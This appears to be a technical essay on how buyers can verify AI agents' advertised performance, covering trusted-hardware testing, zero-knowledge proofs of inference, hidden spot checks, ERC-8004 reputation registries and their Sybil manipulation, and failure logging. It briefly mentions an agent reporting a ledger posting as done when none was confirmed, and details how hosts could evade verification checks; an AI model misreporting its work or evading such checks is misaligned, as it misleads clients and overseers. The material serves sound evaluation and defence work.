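*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a registry that uses trusted hardware to test agents' advertised capabilities. For each capability, the vendor chooses a predicate from a shared library. A predicate is a standard rule for checking evidence that an agent has done a certain kind of task. The agent then performs a sample task in an enclave, and a group of verifiers checks the records of that run against the predicate. If they agree that the run passed, the registry stores the proof on a blockchain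 and marks the agent "Verified".

A sample task can show that an agent is able to do something, but it provides little evidence of how often the agent succeeds. Agent A gets 93% of domestic invoices right, so it would usually pass if tested on one, and its status would not reflect its trouble with foreign invoices. An agent that succeeds on only 60% of invoices would pass 60% of the time on the first attempt, and 84% of the time if its vendor could try twice. TessIndex would be more useful to buyers if it ran a few hundred tasks and published the counts.

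A reported result is also weak evidence about the agent now on sale. The registry can update an agent automatically when its vendor changes the code, and the update procedure Goenka and colleagues describe checks the vendor's signature but doesn't repeat the capability test. Vendors have to renew parts of their registration at set intervals and can refresh the test then, but a fast-changing agent could go through dozens of releases between renewals.

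Goenka and colleagues report no measurements of TessIndex's cost, speed or accuracy. They leave these to future work, along with attacks such as fake capability claims and corrupt verifiers. Nobody has yet shown that the design's central check works.

### Proofs that need no trusted tester

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation had a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used such proofs to verify test results from models with secret weights. The vendor publishes a hash of the weights, H(W), which commits it to them, because different weights would have a different hash. For each test input x with output y, it then proves this statement:

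The vendor knows weights W that match H(W), and the model with those weights gives f(x, W) = y.

The vendor can publish all the outputs so that anyone can compute the score, or keep them private and add a further proof that it counted the correct ones properly. That proof is harder to produce when grading is complicated, for example when the grader has to run a program that the model wrote.

The client no longer has to trust a tester or a hardware maker, but the vendor still chooses what to prove. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every invoice would appear to score 91% if its vendor reran each failure once and proved only the better attempt. To prevent this, a client can supply the random number that determines the model's word choices. Such a proof also can't show that the replies from an agent's tools were genuine, because it takes them as given.

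The early systems were far too slow for agents. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one token from a language model with only 250,000 parameters. At that rate, 320 invoice entries of 100 tokens each would take 2.8 years on one machine. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a later system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for one inference with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models.

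Proving the results of a whole test is now affordable. Solberg (2026) reported in *Sable* in November that one GPU could prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. If each of the importer's 320 invoices took one such sequence, proving the whole test would cost about $20. The proofs would total about 42 gigabytes, and the client would need 19 seconds to check each one on a single processor core. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, so proving every reply would be expensive.

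Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a model's secret weights, so Solberg intends the system for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights. It has handled Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. By default, however, each proof checks only one token, and it doesn't check whether the vendor chose tokens at random as promised.

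Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding can vary between computers. On a sample of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time. Since a single different token can change what an agent does next, a vendor should treat the whole-number version as a separate configuration. A proof about that version supports the reported score only if clients get the same version.

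*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check that needs much less computation. The vendor commits to every intermediate value in the computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. A single check can presumably miss changes to the model outside that path.

### When a hosted agent changes unseen

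Most clients use agents that run on somebody else's servers, so they can't see what produced a reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a host could save money without telling them. It could send some requests to a smaller model, compress the weights, shorten the context, reduce the reasoning budget, change the hidden prompt or return a stored answer to a similar request. Agent A's vendor may not know about such changes either if it rents its model from another company.

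A client who has the model's weights can often detect a substitution by recomputing part of a reply and comparing the internal values. TOPLOC and DiFR, two methods of this kind, also require the full prompt and the random seed. Clients of a closed model have none of these. Song cites two studies as evidence that nobody can detect rare substitutions from the text alone.

These methods also look for changes to the model, but an agent can get worse while its model stays the same. Three changes led to the complaints about Claude Code in early 2026, and all were in the product around the model, so a proof that covered only the weights would have passed throughout.

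Hidden spot checks don't have this limitation, because they test whatever the vendor is serving. The firm takes old invoices whose correct entries it knows, mixes them with its new ones, and keeps the test entries out of its accounts. If agent A's success rate is known to be 70%, these are the numbers of hidden invoices needed to detect a drop 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level:

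| What changed | New success rate | Hidden invoices needed |
|---|---|---|
| A much weaker model handles every invoice | 50% | 44 |
| A slightly weaker model handles every invoice | 60% | 172 |
| An update makes the agent a little worse | 67% | About 1,900 |
| The much weaker model handles one invoice in ten | 68% | About 4,200 |

A small number of spot checks can therefore catch a complete switch to a much worse model, but not a small or occasional change. The firm can improve its odds by choosing the kind of invoice that the agent nearly always gets right. On domestic invoices, where agent A succeeds 93% of the time, about 20 checks would be enough to detect a drop of 20 percentage points.

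The vendor must not be able to recognise the test invoices, or it could send them to the better model. AgentDID's probe would therefore be a poor choice, because its published example sets the same three small tasks each time and changes only the text.

South and colleagues suggest another kind of spot check, in which a client picks a past reply and challenges the vendor to prove that the committed model produced it. If a weaker model wrote one reply in ten, 20 random challenges would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of its replies. Hidden invoices are much less efficient because a weaker model often gets the entry right, whereas it fails a challenge even when its answer is correct. But challenges work only if the vendor has committed to a model in advance and can afford to generate the proofs.

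Song's system extends this idea to hidden prompts and reasoning settings. The host commits to them along with the weights and runs the model with its usual arithmetic. The host then proves that a random sample of the computation behind each reply was correct, within a margin for rounding. A host that sent a whole request to a cheaper model would almost certainly fail this check.

Under the default settings, however, a host could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make the proofs take 6.6 times as much work. The system is also far from ready for large models, since one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. It doesn't check what external tools return, so agent A's vendor could still switch to a worse source of exchange rates.

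### Whether the test resembles the buyer's tasks

The table shows how far each method supports the first three links.

| Method | Test run as stated | Score computed correctly | Tested agent is the one on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDID credential | If the issuer is honest | If the issuer is honest | Only when issued |
| TessIndex | One sample task | Pass or fail, no rate | Only when tested |
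| Attestable audit | If the hardware is secure | By the test's own grader | The model, if an enclave serves the replies |
| Zero-knowledge proof | For the runs the vendor chose to prove | If the outputs are public or the proof covers grading | The model, for each reply the vendor proves |

None of the four can show that the test resembles the buyer's tasks. Suppose agent A's vendor can prove beyond doubt that the agent scored 0.70 at the importer, where 30% of invoices are foreign. A firm with 10% foreign invoices should expect a success rate of 0.85, and one with 60% should expect 0.47, but the proof would be equally valid for both. It would also be valid if the vendor had trained the model on the 320 test invoices, because it shows what the model answered, not how it learned the answers. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

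A buyer can deal with this by supplying the tasks. Trusted hardware could make that easier for firms with confidential data, although Schnabl and colleagues designed their system for auditors and regulators. The firm would take the auditor's place and load a random sample of its own invoices into the enclave, while the vendor loaded agent A. This would hide the invoices from the vendor and the agent's weights and prompts from the firm. The system releases only a single overall result, so the firm should write its test code to report domestic and foreign invoices separately.

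## Performance histories collected in use

A buyer who can't supply test tasks can look at an agent's performance history, which is a record of its results on tasks done for real clients. Real work includes problems that a test writer may not think of, such as invoices with creased scans, odd layouts or missing order numbers. The clients judge the work, not the vendor, and the record grows without anybody paying for a test. But the record is only useful if it is kept honestly and includes the kind of task the buyer has.

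### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for public records about agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. According to Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, its authors came from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. It defines three registries:

- **Identity:** each agent has a numbered token that points to a file, which describes the agent and lists addresses where clients can reach it.
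- **Reputation:** clients rate agents. A rating is a number with up to two tags, which are labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details.
- **Validation:** independent parties record the results of checks on an agent's work, for example after repeating the job.

The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. In the largest study of them, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating up to 13 May on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

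Few of the registrations seem to be working agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. The same stock description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BSC. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents registered there. Of these, 2,144 linked to a description file, and Liu could read only 72 of them.

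### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that a score has to meet before anyone can rely on it:

1. All the ratings behind it measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few false ratings can't move it far.
3. Each rating comes from a real interaction between the client and the agent.
4. Manipulating it costs more than the manipulation earns.

They conclude that the reputation registry meets none of them.

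Ratings have no common scale, because clients can use any tag and almost any number. The standard's examples include star ratings, percentages, response times and dollars of revenue. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of these were revenue figures. Even ratings with the same tag can use different scales. Ethereum had 19 ratings tagged "review", with a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, so some clients were evidently rating out of 5 and others out of 100. A client who gives an agent full marks out of 5 could therefore lower its average.

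Scores also don't carry over between blockchains. For 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, the rank correlation between their two scores was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

**Robustness.** The registry's built-in summary is a plain mean, and a rating can be as large as 10³⁸ in either direction. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, one more rating of this size moves the mean to any target τ:

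v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would lower its score to zero.

The median, which is the middle value when the ratings are in order, would barely move, because even an extreme false rating counts as only one more value at the end of the list. An attacker would need about as many false ratings as there are honest ones to control the median. For this agent, that is some 1,550 ratings, which would cost about $4 at the typical price on Base. A median therefore protects an agent against one malicious client, but not against anyone willing to spend a few dollars.

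Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 rules out extreme values, but an attacker can still add many ratings of 100, and the median doesn't always resist this better than the mean. If an agent has ten honest ratings of 70, an attacker needs twenty ratings of 100 to raise its mean to 90, but only eleven to raise its median to 100.

**Real interactions.** Xiong and colleagues counted a rating as having evidence if its linked file named a payment or a specific task. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings lacked such evidence. One rating without evidence, shown on Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), gives an agent 80 points with no tags. In the comment, the reviewer predicts that the agent's approach will change the industry but doesn't mention any work the agent did.

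They also found that only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever paid any agent by the method agents there usually accept. A client may have paid in another way or used a free service, so a rating without evidence isn't necessarily false, but an orchestrator can't tell which of these ratings are real.

**Cost.** For the typical rated agent, one extra rating of 100 would push the mean past 90. The median cost of submitting that rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that agents on Base had received a median of 70 cents in traceable payments, 259 times the cost of a false rating there. The 70 cents is total income, not the profit from manipulation, and both amounts are tiny. But a false rating would cost no more if an agent began to earn thousands of dollars, so the gap would grow.

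Rules in earlier versions of the standard addressed two of these conditions. In the first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to rate it afterwards. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept that rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The contract that went live has neither rule. Authorisation would protect an honest agent from hostile strangers, but a dishonest vendor could still authorise its own wallets, as the later draft acknowledges.

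### Coordinated ratings

The contract doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a new wallet. Posing as several parties in this way is called a Sybil attack. To look for such attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first put money into each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers whose wallets led back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
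|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Shared funding does not prove coordination. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account, and a company may fund wallets for its real users. The method excludes funders that are smart contracts, but not the ordinary accounts that exchanges often use. The flagged shares therefore probably overestimate fraud, though it is hard to tell by how much.

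The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. Nearly three-quarters of these reviewers' ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of those wallets then gave no more ratings.

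Among agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 on BSC. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings were concentrated on agents that offered a service, where an inflated score would be useful. On Base, they were just as common for agents with no description file, so some operators may only have wanted to make the registry look busy.

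Ratings submitted with a claim of payment were no more trustworthy than ratings with no evidence. On Base, 92.6% of each came from flagged reviewers. The contract does not check the claim, so a reviewer can enter anything.

Ratings are similarly concentrated in Liu's dataset of 10,000 agents, where a single address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings. Many of the ratings record only whether an agent responded, so this address could be an automated monitor rather than a fraud. Its ratings would then help users find agents that don't respond, but not choose between two that do.

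OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that more active agents on Ethereum tend to have higher adjusted reputations. This is weak evidence that the reputations reflect good work, because an operator can generate both the activity and the ratings.

The registries have grown greatly since May, but the problem remains. At the end of November 2026, the tracking site ASPERN counted about 2.36 million registrations and 911,582 ratings across a larger set of blockchains. Ten addresses had written 34% of the ratings, and 92% of rated agents had only one rater. Taking a median doesn't help with those agents, because there is no second rater to compare with the first.

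### Who should calculate the score

The standard's defenders can reply that nobody was supposed to use the raw average. De Rossi and colleagues expected separate services to calculate scores from the public ratings. The current specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, and its summary function requires a list of reviewers to include. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives the example of relying on one known service to check whether agents are reachable. According to Singh, people who discussed the proposal also worried that one official score would invite gaming and give too much power to whoever calculated it.

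This division of labour is reasonable and works for an orchestrator that already knows some honest reviewers, but it doesn't help others much. Services that rate the reviewers were supposed to emerge, but Xiong and colleagues found that they did not yet exist. A scoring service also can't recover information nobody recorded, such as whether a job took place or whether "4" meant 4 out of 5.

Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to the standard itself:

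- Hide registrations that don't lead to a working agent.
- Give each tag a fixed unit and range.
- Replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require evidence of a payment or task, or at least show how many ratings have it.
- Make influence expensive, for example with a deposit that a reviewer loses if a dispute shows the rating to be false.
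- Treat wallets with the same funder as one reviewer.

The first two recommendations would be easy to adopt and would probably do no harm. Grouping wallets by funder is riskier because it would count honest customers of the same exchange as one reviewer, while an attacker could avoid being grouped by funding each wallet from a different source. Xiong and colleagues leave testing the recommendations to future work.

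The validation registry could provide better evidence than ratings, but in September 2026 it was still not part of the official main-network deployment. Quicknode (2026) listed it as "mainnet pending" in April, with versions only on test networks. In September, Singh reported that its designers had withdrawn it to rework it with specialists in trusted hardware. Until it is deployed, clients that want independent checks have to arrange them through particular providers.

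### Gaps in an honest history

Suppose every rating came from a real client who told the truth. Agent A's history shows 38 successes in 40 jobs, all of them routine invoices. That is a success rate of 95%, with a Wilson interval of 83.5% to 98.6%.

If agent A is the version that succeeds on 90% of routine invoices and 50% of disputed ones, a firm with equal numbers of each should expect a success rate of 70%, far below the bottom of the interval. The firm can't correct for this by reweighting the results to match its own mix, because there are no results for disputed invoices.

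**Selection of tasks.** The 40 jobs may all be routine because the vendor turns down difficult work. Histories can also mislead when firms simply send each job to the agent that does it better. Agent B succeeds on 80% of routine invoices and 70% of disputed ones, so firms that know both agents would send routine invoices to agent A and disputed ones to agent B. After a year, the histories would show success rates of about 90% for agent A and 70% for agent B. A new firm using these figures to choose an agent for disputed invoices would pick agent A, whose success rate on them is 20 points lower than agent B's.

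The better existing clients are at matching agents to jobs, the more the histories reflect how hard the jobs were. Breaking the results down by task type helps only if the types capture why clients chose one agent over the other. Otherwise, agent B's "routine" invoices might still be harder than agent A's.

Performance histories can overstate an agent's success rate because some failures go unrecorded. If agent A's history shows 38 successes in 40 runs, but ten more runs timed out and left no record, its real success rate was 38 out of 50, or 76%. Clients may not bother to rate a job they abandoned, and they can't report an error they haven't noticed. Some formats make this worse by counting any session that ends normally as a success, as ATEP usually does.

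Vendors can also discard an agent's whole history by dropping its old identity and registering it again. If 100 agents each have a 60% chance of succeeding at any job, about 17 of them will succeed at least eight times in ten jobs by luck. If the vendors of the other 83 register them again, the remaining histories will show an average success rate of 83%. A vendor can also buy a good history, because an ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings go with it.

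**Version changes.** Perhaps agent A succeeded in all of its first 30 jobs, then its vendor replaced the model and it succeeded in 8 of the next 10. The interval for the current version is 49% to 94%, much wider than for the full history. An ERC-8004 client wouldn't know where in the record the model changed. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't include the language model, even though the agent's behaviour depends on the model.

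**Newcomers.** A new agent has no history, and clients who choose by history won't give it the jobs it needs to build one. Some scoring rules add to the problem. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for combining ratings from several blockchains, halves the score of an agent with one rating and counts the score in full only once the agent has 1,024. An honest newcomer would need a long time to earn that many ratings, while a dishonest one could buy them on Base for less than $3.

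Records of only a few jobs deserve caution in proportion to their uncertainty. A simple method is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. An agent with three successes in three jobs would then score 80%, while agent A would score 93%. An orchestrator should also receive the number of jobs, so that it can distinguish a new agent from a mediocre one.

### Logging every outcome

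Agents could log failures automatically instead of leaving clients to report them. Mih (2026) proposes a format for this in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, an individual's Internet-Draft written for an IETF working group on transparent, signed records. An action capsule records one action by an agent, and the software must create one even when a rule blocks the action, a person refuses it, or it times out or crashes. Mih argues that a log of successes alone suffers from survivorship bias.

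When agent A posts an invoice, the capsule would work like this:

1. The software writes down who the agent acted for, what it did, which checks it ran and how the action ended.
2. It computes a hash of the record, which serves as the capsule's identifier.
3. The vendor can sign the identifier and register it in a public log that only allows additions.
4. If the client later reverses or disputes the entry, a new capsule records that. The old one stays as it was.

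A capsule also distinguishes an action the agent sent from one it saw completed. To mark a posting as confirmed, the software must include a hash of the ledger's reply. This would catch an agent that reports a posting as done when the ledger never replied.

A confirmation doesn't show that the entry was correct, though, because the ledger would also return "saved" for an invoice in the wrong currency. Capsules can therefore supply the number of attempts, but someone still has to check how many were correct.

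They also rely on the vendor to follow the rules. A capsule proves that nobody has altered a record since the vendor signed it, but Mih acknowledges that it can't prove the record was true when the software wrote it. If the vendor's software never creates a capsule for a failed job, there may be no record of the failure. Having both sides sign is a partial remedy. The draft has three levels, depending on whether the client's side is missing, has only acknowledged receipt, or has also signed the result. A buyer could count only jobs with a result signed by both sides, but that would exclude jobs that clients abandoned.

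This scheme handles version changes better than ERC-8004 does. Each capsule has an optional epoch identifier, which the vendor should change whenever it swaps the model or revises the agent's rules. A special capsule marks the start of each epoch, so a client can select only the results since the last change.

### Payment records and old results

Tying ratings to payments would make false ratings more expensive, provided the registry checks the payment. Escrow also creates a record before anyone knows how the job will turn out. Most of the payment claims on Base point to one escrow contract, which records an entry when a job opens and another when the agent is paid or the client is refunded. Dividing the number of paid jobs by the number opened would count failures even if the client never left a rating.

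Xiong and colleagues couldn't match these payments to agents because the address that receives the money is not the one the agent lists in its ERC-8004 registration. A shared job number would solve that. The harder problem is that a vendor can hire its own agent from a second wallet and get its money back, minus fees, so a false rating costs only the fees. Weighting each rating by the size of the payment would help only if the fees rose with the payment.

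Older results should count for less, but it isn't obvious how much less. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where agents share ratings of tools, data sources and services, with evidence attached. Cairn gives older ratings less weight and scores items with few ratings cautiously. Chard tested it against simulated reviewers who lied or worked together.

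Discounting by age is easy because every rating has a date, but it gives too little weight to good evidence about an agent that hasn't changed for six months and too much to results from before an update made yesterday. Discounting by version is more accurate if the history identifies the version. For example, an orchestrator could count each result from before agent A's model change as one-fifth of a result. The 30 old successes would then count as 6, and the estimated success rate would be 14 out of 16, or 88%, compared with 80% from the new jobs alone and 95% from the full history. The right fraction depends on how much a typical update changes success rates, which a platform could estimate from agents with many jobs before and after an update.

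### Trial jobs assigned at random

None of these remedies deals with the selection of tasks. To deal with it, an orchestrator has to assign some jobs at random. If it tosses a coin to decide whether agent A or agent B gets each disputed invoice, the two agents will get invoices of similar difficulty, even if nobody can say what makes an invoice difficult.

Each agent would need to handle about 90 disputed invoices to give the comparison an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point gap between them. Sending 90 disputes to agent A instead of agent B means about 18 more errors, which would cost only $54 if each takes $3 of a clerk's time to correct. When a job can be done twice without harm, it is better to run both agents on the same invoice and post only one entry. Random assignment is more useful for jobs that can be done only once, such as negotiating with a supplier.

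An orchestrator doesn't have to use even odds. Suppose it has 1,000 invoices, of which 800 are routine, and sends agent A a random 95% of the routine ones and 20% of the disputed ones. Agent A then succeeds on 684 of 760 routine invoices and 20 of 40 disputed ones, or 88% overall. If the orchestrator has recorded the odds, it can divide each number of successes by the chance that agent A got the job:

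684/0.95 + 20/0.20 = 720 + 100 = 820

The corrected rate is 82%, which is what agent A would achieve on all 1,000. Dividing by small odds makes the estimate noisier, because each disputed invoice now counts as five. If agent A had no chance of getting a disputed invoice, as may have been true of the 40 jobs in its history, the rate could not be corrected.

Random trials also let new agents build a record. An orchestrator could reserve 5% of its invoices for agents with short records, and a clerk could check the entries. Using only small invoices would limit the risk, but the results would then show only how well a new agent handles small invoices, and the firm would still have to test it on large ones.
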